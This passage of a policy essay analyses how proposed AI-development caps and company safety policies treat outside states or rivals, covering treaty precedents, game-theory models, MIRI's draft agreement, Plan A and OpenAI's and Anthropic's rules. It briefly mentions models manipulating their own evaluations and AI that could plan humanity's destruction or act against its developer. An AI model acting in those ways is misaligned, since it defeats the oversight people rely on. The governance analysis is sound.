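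However, any signatory could waive some or all of these conditions for itself by declaration. If it waived all of them, the treaty bound it at once. Mexico did this in 1967, and by April 1969 the treaty was in force for eleven states, enough to begin setting up its agency. Brazil ratified in 1968 and Chile in 1974, but neither waived the conditions until 1994, the year Argentina ratified with a waiver. Cuba was the last to join, in 2002. NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty* lists 33 ratifications, which is every state in the region.

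The waiver in the Treaty of Tlatelolco did not push Brazil or Argentina into joining. They had competing nuclear programmes and joined after settling that rivalry between themselves. But without the waiver, they would have delayed their neighbours for a quarter of a century. The waiver worked partly because most of those neighbours had no weapons programme to give up. A state with leading AI developers would give up far more by accepting a cap before its rivals did, so it would be much less likely to use a waiver.

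The same article contains a non-party clause. If a new nuclear power appeared after the treaty was in force for the whole region, the treaty could be suspended for any member that requested it and had not waived the condition about nuclear powers. The suspension would end when the new power accepted the treaty's protocol. Most members had given up this option by waiving the condition, and no member has used it.

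### What changes when a holdout joins

In the ten-state example, the effect of a new member depends on how many there are already. The fourth turns a useless group into a working treaty, worth 0.5 to each member and 4 to each outsider. The fifth adds 1 to what every other state gets, but it also means that any one member can leave and go from 1.5 to 4, because the other four will carry on. A treaty that grows past its threshold therefore needs to give members another reason to stay, such as reputation or trade. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used the threat of trade restrictions against non-parties.

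The test-ban treaty takes effect 180 days after every state on its list has ratified it, and nine have not. A ratification by one of the nine would change no state's treaty duties unless it was the last, which would bind every state that had ratified. This makes the final holdout very important and gives the others an excuse to wait.

If C joins A and B's cap, its next training run above the cap breaches the agreement instead of triggering the non-party clause, and A and B can inspect its data centres. The clause also protects C if a fourth state, D, builds a comparable system. But if A and B have already raised their limits because of C, C will probably insist on joining at the higher level.

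### Models of rivalry over AI

Recent game theory on AI agreements has focused on two rivals, often with the United States and China in mind. In these models, restraint can be in both states' interest, but this result depends heavily on the numbers assumed and on the absence of a third state.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examined a proposal to fit AI chips with devices that could prove to other states how their owners were using them. In an appendix they calculated when two rivals would keep an agreement. Cooperation is worth 1 to each. Winning an AI race is worth U, while losing it is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. The first state to break the agreement starts a race. The race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and otherwise that state wins with probability p. Breaking the agreement does not pay as long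 as

U × (1 − d) × p < 1

The paper assumes that U is at most 1.5 and d is at least 10 per cent. It relates the figure for d to a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. Under these assumptions, the agreement holds if p is below 0.74, so a state would need about a three-in-four chance of winning before cheating made sense. In the paper's view, quick detection would make such a high chance very unlikely.

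The result is sensitive to U, the value of winning, as they acknowledge. If U is 2, the limit on p falls to 0.56, and the risk of catastrophe has to rise to about a third to bring the limit back to its earlier value. They also say racing is never worthwhile when the risk is above 1/U, but their inequality implies a threshold of 1 − 1/U. This correction helps their case when U is 1.5, because the threshold becomes a third instead of two-thirds, but hurts it when U is above 2.

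A state that is well ahead is harder to recruit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race might still join, but with their main figures its expected value from racing is 1.08, slightly more than from joining. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or if the weaker state offered concessions.

Whether cheating could be detected quickly is also in dispute. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in September 2026 that the United States could not verify whether China was honouring a commitment on AI, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). If he is right, the first state to cheat could build a long lead, and p might be well above 0.74.

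The calculation includes no third states, although Aarne and Petrie write elsewhere that most real policy goals need some assurance that all relevant actors are complying. Suppose that a third state, C, has a probability q of overtaking both parties while they keep their agreement, and that a race between them would leave C behind. Keeping the agreement is now worth only 1 − q. If q is 20 per cent, the chance of winning the race, p, has to stay below 0.59 for the agreement to hold. If q is a third, the risk from C is enough to make breaking the agreement the better choice for either party, even at 50 per cent odds of winning.

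In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when self-interest alone would lead a state to pause work on superintelligence, which they define as AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant fields. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race. Racing raises a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth between 0, if the winner takes all, and 1, if winning brings no advantage.

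The decisive number is the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. For two equally capable states, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give the following minimum costs at which a state prefers to pause:

| Assumptions | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
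| Winner's advantage cut to 70 per cent, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they put the cost below 1.6. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each prefers to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

A clause that releases a state when its rival races makes most sense in this middle range. The state would race in reply, so the threat is believable. Below the range, both states would still be better off if both paused, but each would race even if the other kept the agreement. Above it, neither state would use the release.

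A fourth situation can arise when the states are unequal. Suppose one state, the leader, would win 90 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused. Under the assumptions in the first row, a cost between about 1 and 3.7 leads the leader to pause even though the weaker state races. This raises the weaker state's chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. A lapse clause would not deter the weaker state from racing, because it knows that the leader prefers to keep pausing.

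A pause in this model is less than a ban, because one state still reaches superintelligence safely even when both pause. The paper also argues that governments see the harm from a catastrophe as rising, but some of its evidence is out of date. It cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

The paper models only two players on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated. It predicts that more players would shrink the range of conditions in which a moratorium is rational. In the model, a catastrophe harms everyone, so a third state that raced and won would expose two pausing states to the same 15 per cent risk. They would lose much of the benefit of pausing, but not all of it, because they would still have removed the risk from their own systems.

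Martin and Kelly (2026) reached a similar conclusion for the two leading powers in two November articles on the legal site Just Security. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published the next day, argues that states can constrain how developers build and release frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. This addresses Sacks's objection about checking on China. But an argument that restraint is rational for these two states still holds when there is a third only if the third is too far behind to matter, or if the two can restrain it.

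### Reassuring members without empowering outsiders

The case for a non-party clause is that it limits what a state can lose by joining. Aarne and Petrie's figures allow a rough estimate of this benefit. If A and B race from the start with equal chances, each has an expected payoff of 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.68. If they join an agreement without a clause and C overtakes them, each gets 0. With a clause, they resume racing and each gets 0.68, provided they notice C in time and can still beat it. On these assumptions, joining with a clause is never worse than having no agreement, while joining without one is better than racing only if the chance that C overtakes them is below about a third.

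A clause can also lapse when there is no real danger, because of a bad estimate or because a party wants an excuse. Each such lapse lowers A's and B's payoffs by about 0.32 apiece, the difference between cooperating and racing. Being overtaken lowers them by 1. The clause is worth having if it lapses less than about three times as often as C would really have overtaken them. This limit may be less generous than it sounds, since in December 1936 Britain and Japan both used their escalator clause without naming a single foreign ship. The arithmetic also treats defeat by a rival as equal to a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If defeat were worth 0.2 instead of 0, being overtaken and lapsing needlessly would both do A and B less harm, and the acceptable ratio would rise slightly, to about 3.4.

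The effect on C is harder to predict. If C is far behind, the parties' restraint helps it catch up, and the threat that A and B will resume building may persuade it to stay below the trigger. If C is about to overtake them anyway, or wants to divide A and B, the threat does little to deter it.

A state outside the agreement might ask for chips, aid or an exemption in return for stopping work on a partly built data centre. States already bargain over the conditions for joining agreements. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* finds that a country with enough bargaining power can secure a participation threshold that lets it free-ride, even though requiring every country to take part would be efficient.

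An outsider that could overtake the member states, A and B, has leverage even without a lapse clause. A and B would offer more to stop such a rival if the agreement kept them from matching it than if the clause freed them to do so. The clause gives new leverage mainly to outsiders whose systems would trigger it without threatening anyone. A and B can remove that leverage by naming the few states whose systems can trigger the clause. They would still have to bargain with the named states, as they would without the clause.

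## What proposed AI agreements say about states outside them

Researchers have drafted several AI agreements in enough detail to show what would happen if a state outside them built comparable systems. Some would release the parties from their limits. Others would keep the limits and provide for action against that state, and one would require the parties to tighten their limits.

### A five-year cap with a way out

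Finke designs an agreement for the NATO states and China. He expects them to press other states to sign, and thinks it likely that every state able to host frontier AI development would do so. But he plans for the worse case, in which a few weaker competitors stay out. His scheme has these parts:

- A cap on training compute lasts five years.
- During that time a new organisation writes the conditions for raising the cap. They must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic disruption of society.
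- The parties have to accept the conditions. If they can't agree within five years, they may extend the cap by two years or end it.
- A party may leave over extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

Only the last part deals with outsiders. Finke imagines a state that was far behind acquiring enough chips for a training run at the cap and starting to build a data centre for them. He wants the parties to have time to stay ahead of it, so a party that left for this reason would be leaving to develop AI. That is in tension with his view that the important risks from AI development fall on all of humanity, whoever does it.

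Finke chooses the withdrawal clause even though it scores poorly on the quality he ranks highest. He grades possible exit terms on four qualities, and this one gets a low mark for accuracy, meaning how well a condition tracks whether the danger has passed. It also gets a low mark for how easily others can verify it, and a high mark only for preserving sovereignty. The choice is easier to understand given his assumption that little except reputation would hold the great powers to the agreement, since a state with no lawful way out would be more likely to cheat.

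The five-year deadline gives the parties another way to leave the cap. If an extension needs everyone's agreement, a party worried about C could refuse it, and the cap would end without anyone citing an extraordinary event. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of parties approve the conditions for raising the cap. That would make deadlock less likely, though an outvoted party could still withdraw.

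Finke looked for precedents in arms control and environmental agreements from the Washington naval treaty to the Paris climate agreement, and found none with criteria that void the treaty entirely. His survey leaves out the war treaties of 1868 to 1907, whose rules lapsed between parties once a non-party joined the fighting. It also leaves out the naval treaties of 1930 and 1936, which would have suited his purpose better than most of the agreements he examined. Their escalator clauses raised the limits on warships in the same way that he models relaxing an AI cap, as a series of increases in a number.

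He cites the relative success of the Washington treaty as one reason to omit the withdrawal clause when no outsider can reach the frontier. The comparison partly holds, because in 1922 no navy outside that treaty could challenge the five inside it. But any of the five could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, and Japan eventually did.

Finke also considers keeping the cap until states have created a single global AI project to develop frontier systems under common control. He notes that if the treaty required a particular state to take part, that state would have considerable influence over how long the agreement stayed in force. If that state were outside the agreement, it could keep every party under the cap by refusing to join the project. Under a non-party clause, an outsider's leverage comes instead from threatening to build comparable systems.

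### Keeping the parties bound and acting on the outsider

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, has published the most detailed version of the opposite design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

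Parties may not train models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and they need approval from American and Chinese inspectors for any training run above 10²² FLOP. They must also move every cluster of more than 16 H100-class chips into monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) They must stop research that would advance AI towards superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, they think the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore conclude that the halt has to cover every country. Finke instead responds to the same danger by letting the parties leave the agreement.

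Nothing an outsider does would loosen the parties' duties. The limits could become stricter, because the head of the coalition's technical body may change the training thresholds immediately when delay would create a security risk. After thirty days, the change needs approval from the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus.

An outsider would face pressure in roughly this order:

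- Parties presume against any sale of AI chips, or of the equipment for making them, to a non-party.
- They sell it other advanced chips only with the coalition's authorisation. "Advanced" covers anything made on a 28-nanometre process or better, and manufacturers still use that process for many ordinary products, including parts for cars.
- Non-parties may rent computing power in the parties' monitored data centres, but Scher and colleagues say that the coalition could cut this off, along with access to AI models over the internet.
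- If these controls fail, the parties use diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and may then turn to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project.

Under Article I, each party must assist, or at least not impede, other parties' reasonable measures to prevent such development in non-party states. If the United States acted against a company in a non-party country friendly to China, China would have to help or at least not interfere.

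The draft also contains a presumption that might settle the question of what C is building. Under Article II, AI development that breaks the training limits without the technical body's authorisation counts as an attempt to create superintelligence. Read literally, this also covers states outside the agreement. A and B would then not need to compare C's model with their own, but C would be treated as seeking superintelligence because it exceeded a limit it had never accepted.

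Taiwan could cooperate with the agreement without joining it. Its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China would object to its joining as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the NPT either, yet it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They propose a similar arrangement for AI.

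### Leaving without the means to build

Article XV appears in the version of the draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers. It opens with the usual supreme-interests clause. The notice period is twelve months, three times as long as Finke's. During that year, the departing state must let inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous systems after it leaves.

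In practice it would hand over all its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment, or permanently disable them. If credible evidence later suggested that it was working towards superintelligence, it would face the same "protective actions" as any other non-party.

The usual supreme-interests clause lets a state withdraw and regain the freedom it gave up. The United States, for example, left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to build missile defences. Under terms like Article XV of the proposed AI agreement, it would have had to destroy its interceptor factories before its withdrawal took effect. Under such terms, a state that feared AI development outside the agreement would gain nothing by leaving, and would be worse prepared if an outside state built a comparable system.

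Scher and colleagues have some doubts about whether parties would stay in the agreement. In a footnote to Article XV, they note that treaties of unlimited duration sometimes end because a party's withdrawal makes them ineffective, as with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. They also worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry with the coalition's help and then withdraw. Sales of chip-making equipment would therefore need approval from both the United States and China, even when the buyer was a party.

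The paper also acknowledges that leaders may come to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Article XV makes lawful withdrawal unattractive, but a government that had decided to race would not necessarily wait twelve months and surrender its chips. It could expel the inspectors and start training on the chips it already had.

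### The trade rules of the Montreal Protocol

The chip embargo that Scher and colleagues propose draws mostly on arms control and on Western export controls against the communist bloc during the Cold War. Those controls were meant to hold a rival back. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is in some ways a better comparison because its trade rules were also meant to make outsiders join.

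Article 4 of the protocol required parties to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties, starting in 1990. An amendment agreed that year added a ban on exports to non-parties, starting in 1993. The parties also listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and restricted imports of those products from non-parties. They considered extending the ban to goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronic components cleaned with solvents, but decided this was impractical.

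A country that stayed out could therefore keep producing the chemicals but would lose much of its export market and, if it relied on imports, its supply. These losses would grow as more countries joined. Parties could still trade normally with a non-party if they found, at a meeting, that it was complying with the protocol's controls and had supplied the data to show it. A state that withdrew would face the same restrictions as other non-parties.

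Every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. The trade rules probably helped, but it is hard to say how much because states had other reasons to join. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply, and industry was already finding substitutes for the banned chemicals.

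An AI agreement could include the same exception quite easily. If C stayed outside but obeyed the cap and admitted inspectors, A and B could sell it chips. The incentives would be harder to copy. A country that gave up ozone-depleting chemicals could still make refrigerators, but one that gave up frontier AI would have no comparable substitute. Scher and colleagues propose offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, as well as security benefits. That might satisfy a state that mainly wants to use AI, but probably not one that wants to match the United States.

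### The case for acting on outsiders

If a single uncontrolled AI system could harm everyone, stopping a state outside the agreement from building one is the only response that reduces the danger. The outside state also cannot end the parties' restraint by building, because their cap holds either way.

A threat to withhold chips is also easier to believe than a threat to abandon the cap. Abandoning the cap could leave the parties worse off, as in the example of the ten states. If they refuse to sell chips to C, their chipmakers lose sales, but the cap stays in place.

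The supply chain for AI chips makes an embargo unusually practical. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so an outsider that could not replace them would fall behind even if it had stockpiled them before the embargo. China is the main exception because it is developing its own supply chain, but under this plan it would help enforce the embargo.

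### Coercion, escalation and who would accept

C has not consented to any of this. A and B need no permission to stop selling it chips, but they would need a legal basis outside their treaty to disable its data centres. The UN Charter forbids the use of force against a state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and a treaty between A and B cannot give them rights over C. They would have a slightly better argument against a state that had signed and then withdrawn, because the law of treaties lets some duties survive withdrawal if the treaty says so. Even then, the Charter would prevail wherever it conflicted with the treaty.

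States have used force to stop weapons programmes anyway, with mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 because it believed Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then put far more effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq more determined to get one.

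The risk of war depends heavily on which state is the outsider. Sabotaging a data centre in a small country might lead only to protests, whereas Russia or India could respond with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues chose not to require parties to put data centres far from cities, partly because they think governments could shut down an offending one without much collateral damage. This is plausible if its owners cooperate or someone cuts its power, but much less plausible if the owners have guards and backup generators.

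MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as similar to earlier ones on nuclear nonproliferation. The NPT probably limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after announcing its withdrawal. The drafters acknowledge these failures in a footnote to Article I, on the site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and argue that a single superintelligence built by a non-party would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. Their treaty would therefore have to work much better than the NPT.

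Denying chips also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, which 16 H100 chips could perform in about three days. Progress would presumably slow if researchers in the United States and China stopped working on better algorithms, which is why the draft also restricts research. But the restriction would not apply to researchers in C, and some of the field's best researchers might move there.

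The great powers may be the least likely to accept such terms. American governments have left arms control treaties they no longer found useful, and the Senate seems unlikely to approve one that required the United States to surrender its AI chips if it withdrew. The Executive Council acts only by consensus, so it could not authorise action against either of its two founding members. Other governments would see that the strictest withdrawal rules were hardest to enforce against the two states that wrote them.

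Countries such as France, India and Russia would initially have no vote on the Council. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to use their influence to attract nearly all other states, but accept that the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other strong countries will join only if it serves their interests. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement.

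### Denying technology without limiting oneself

Governments already restrict outsiders' access to AI technology, but without capping their own systems. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, signed the San Francisco Declaration. They promised to keep sensitive technologies, including those essential to AI supply chains, from "hostile actors". According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*, a US official expected Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, where ASML is based, to sign as well.

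The declaration does not name China. Asked about it the next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said there should be no "forming exclusive groupings" on AI (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). An article on China-US Focus reports that China widely regards the American-led AI framework as an exclusive system of rules and alliances.

This history would make it harder to offer China a part in enforcing a chip embargo. A column in Jewish World Review argues that Beijing already takes the risks of AI seriously, and that the difficulty is persuading officials that "AI safety is not another name for holding China back". The United States would have to stop withholding chips from China and help it withhold them from others. If China stayed outside the agreement, it could retaliate. Korea JoongAng Daily notes that China has already tightened exports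 of the rare earths that advanced industries need.

### Tightening the parties' limits

A proposal published online shortly before the Washington summit of September 2026 instead borrows the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. For AI, breakout time would be the time a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the most capable permitted systems to gravely dangerous ones. The proposal aims for two to three years, so that at least one year remains if the estimate proves too optimistic.

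The limits would then have to change whenever somebody shortened that time. Suppose C publishes the weights of a model stronger than A and B permit. Anyone can start from C's model, so a rogue developer has less work left to do. To restore the margin, A and B would lower how much computing power any one organisation may hold. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method instead, A and B might order developers to destroy the weights of their strongest permitted model.

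This is the reverse of a non-party clause, since C's progress tightens the limits on the parties. The rule makes sense if the parties mainly fear rogue developers, because chips are easier to take out of circulation than a published model. A government that mainly fears C would find the rule very hard to accept, because C would have pulled ahead of A and B and forced them to slow down further, and it could do this repeatedly by publishing more models. The parties would also need some way to stop C itself, because a lower limit on their own chips has no effect on C's. The proposal envisages military action against the most harmful rogue actors but doesn't go into detail.

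### Bringing the important outsiders in

*AI 2040* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how an agreement might expand. In this scenario, subtitled "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, write that the deal would begin with those two countries and ultimately include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what it was doing.

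Until an outside state joined, chip controls would be the main restraint on it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would tell manufacturers to supply only licensed customers and would send auditors and inspectors to check. The article calls this easy because the relevant companies and factories are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands might dispute that description, and each would have bargaining power.

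Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. This would leave most outsiders with very little, but if the world had 20 million H100-class chips, the remaining 1 per cent would still be 200,000 chips, scattered over many sites.

Plan A also makes its pause temporary, using it to give safety research time to catch up. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that a permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that the chance of somebody secretly developing superintelligence grows the longer a pause lasts. A shorter pause gives outsiders less time to build comparable systems, but it helps only if the safety research succeeds in that time.

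Outside states would learn more from the parties to Plan A than from the parties to MIRI's agreement. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader quoted Kokotajlo as wanting ideas about AI to be "totally transparent to the public" and objected that this would spread better algorithms. Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The openness might reassure suspicious outsiders, but it would also give them the parties' best methods without requiring anything in return.

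Other critics doubt that the two founding members would get that far. Semafor wrote in July 2026 that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders suddenly set aside politics and personal interest. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the Chinese state is good at financing infrastructure and directing companies but poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military-linked work. If he is right, the United States would struggle to verify what its main partner was doing, and would find it even harder to verify what a state outside the agreement was doing.

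### Slowing down before the rival has joined

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman 2026) describes Amodei's proposal as action at three levels, first inside the leading companies, then among companies and governments, and finally across the whole world, including China. China would thus be outside the arrangement at first, while American companies were already slowing down.

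Amodei's earlier writing suggests how he would deal with that period. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June he presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use export controls to wall itself off from autocracies. Anthropic has likewise urged the United States and its allies not to make it easier for China to catch up. Under this approach, export controls would preserve the lead that allows American companies to slow down, but they would also give China a reason to see the slowdown as a tactic, which could make the global stage harder to reach.

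Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who formerly led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the first two levels may depend on the third. She argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

She proposes that the two governments agree on early warning signs, such as a sharp rise in how much AI research AI systems do on their own, or increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations. Developers would slow or pause specified work when these signs showed that dangerous abilities were arriving faster than safeguards. Like the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, her proposal makes restraint depend on danger, not on a rival's strength. She accepts that verification will be imperfect, and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that both sides prefer to comply.

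Her reasoning also applies to a third capable state, C. The fight against money laundering offers one way to put pressure on C without force. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body whose risk group Wagman once chaired, has about forty members, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and many of those countries are not members. Banks then treat transactions with the listed countries more cautiously. A similar list for AI could warn chip suppliers and cloud companies about C, though it would have little effect on a country that made its own chips.

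The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, asks the two governments only for an emergency line for urgent safety concerns and a shared definition of the kind of threat that would lead them to pace AI development in future. Neither step requires a cap, so neither would expose the two countries to a state outside the agreement that kept building AI systems.

### The proposals side by side

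| Proposal | Trigger | Effect on the parties | Effect on the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | A party decides that extraordinary events, such as an outsider nearing the frontier, have endangered it | That party may leave after four months | Diplomatic pressure to sign |
| Scher and colleagues | For the embargo, being a non-party; for stronger measures, evidence of work towards superintelligence | They stay bound and must assist, or not impede, action against the outsider | No AI chips, then sanctions and possibly disruption of its projects |
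| Breakout-time proposal | Somebody releases a model or method that brings dangerous AI closer | They hold less computing power and may have to destroy their strongest models | None from the tighter limits; possible military action against the most harmful rogue actors |
| Plan A of the AI Futures Project | A state has a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain | They bring that state into the agreement | Chips only for licensed customers |
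| Amodei, in Wagman's account | None specified | Companies act first, followed by wider coordination among companies and governments | China and others join at the global stage |
| Wagman | Agreed warning signs that dangerous abilities are outpacing safeguards | They slow or pause specified work | The main rival has to be a party for restraint to make sense |

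## Company safety rules that loosen when a rival goes ahead

Two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, already have rules in their safety policies that depend on what competitors do. Each company adopted its rules unilaterally, but had to specify the same things as a non-party clause, namely what a rival must do and what then changes, for AI systems instead of warships.

### OpenAI's clause on "marginal risk"

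OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model counts as High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and as Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must not release a High model, or continue developing a Critical one, until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

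A section on "marginal risk" lets OpenAI lower its safeguards because of a rival:

- The trigger is that another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.
- OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
- It must judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
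- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to back up that claim.

OpenAI can loosen its rules only in the area where the rival's system is dangerous, so a rival's unsafe cyber model would not let OpenAI drop its protections against biological weapons. When OpenAI announced the framework, it mentioned only systems that a rival releases. The full text also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, which would be much harder to confirm.

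The idea behind the clause is that OpenAI's safeguards achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help from another company. This is fairly persuasive for deliberate misuse, since an attacker will choose the least guarded model. It is much less persuasive if the danger is that a model acts against its developer's wishes, because a rival's uncontrolled system does not make OpenAI's any safer. The clause does not distinguish between the two dangers, so OpenAI would have to do so when it judged the overall risk.

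The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's prevents two companies with the same rule from undercutting each other in turn. But if one developer is careless, all the others may lower their safeguards to just above its level. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 10 on some scale and the rival's rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still comply, provided it judged that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

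A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions apart from this clause. When the company's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a release's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other developers' models. This part of the framework does not require rigorous confirmation or a public announcement.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the framework more broadly, saying it "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance. If the normal standard is vague, outsiders will struggle to notice when OpenAI lowers it.

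The clause is probably still in force. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. Eleven days later it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes new safety reviews at each stage of a model's development. But the company does not appear to have published a replacement for the April 2025 text by early December.

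### Anthropic's dependence on its lead

Anthropic used to make a stricter promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The first version, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate measures in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. However, the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

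Version 3.0 replaced this approach in February 2026. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that it cannot commit to the recommendations alone. An appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets out three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
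|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
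| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the case that a non-party clause usually addresses, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic does not commit to delay in that case, though it says it would strongly consider pausing even where the appendix does not require it. One such competitor is enough to remove the duty in the second row, much as a single non-party belligerent released everyone else in the war from the Hague rules. Anthropic's version is narrower because only competitors at or near the frontier count.

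The two companies' rules also differ when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place unless it can confirm that a rival has gone ahead without comparable ones. Anthropic has to delay only when it has good evidence that its rivals are either well behind or careful, so without that evidence it has no duty to delay. Anthropic accepts that it will often not know which situation applies and will have to use its best judgement.

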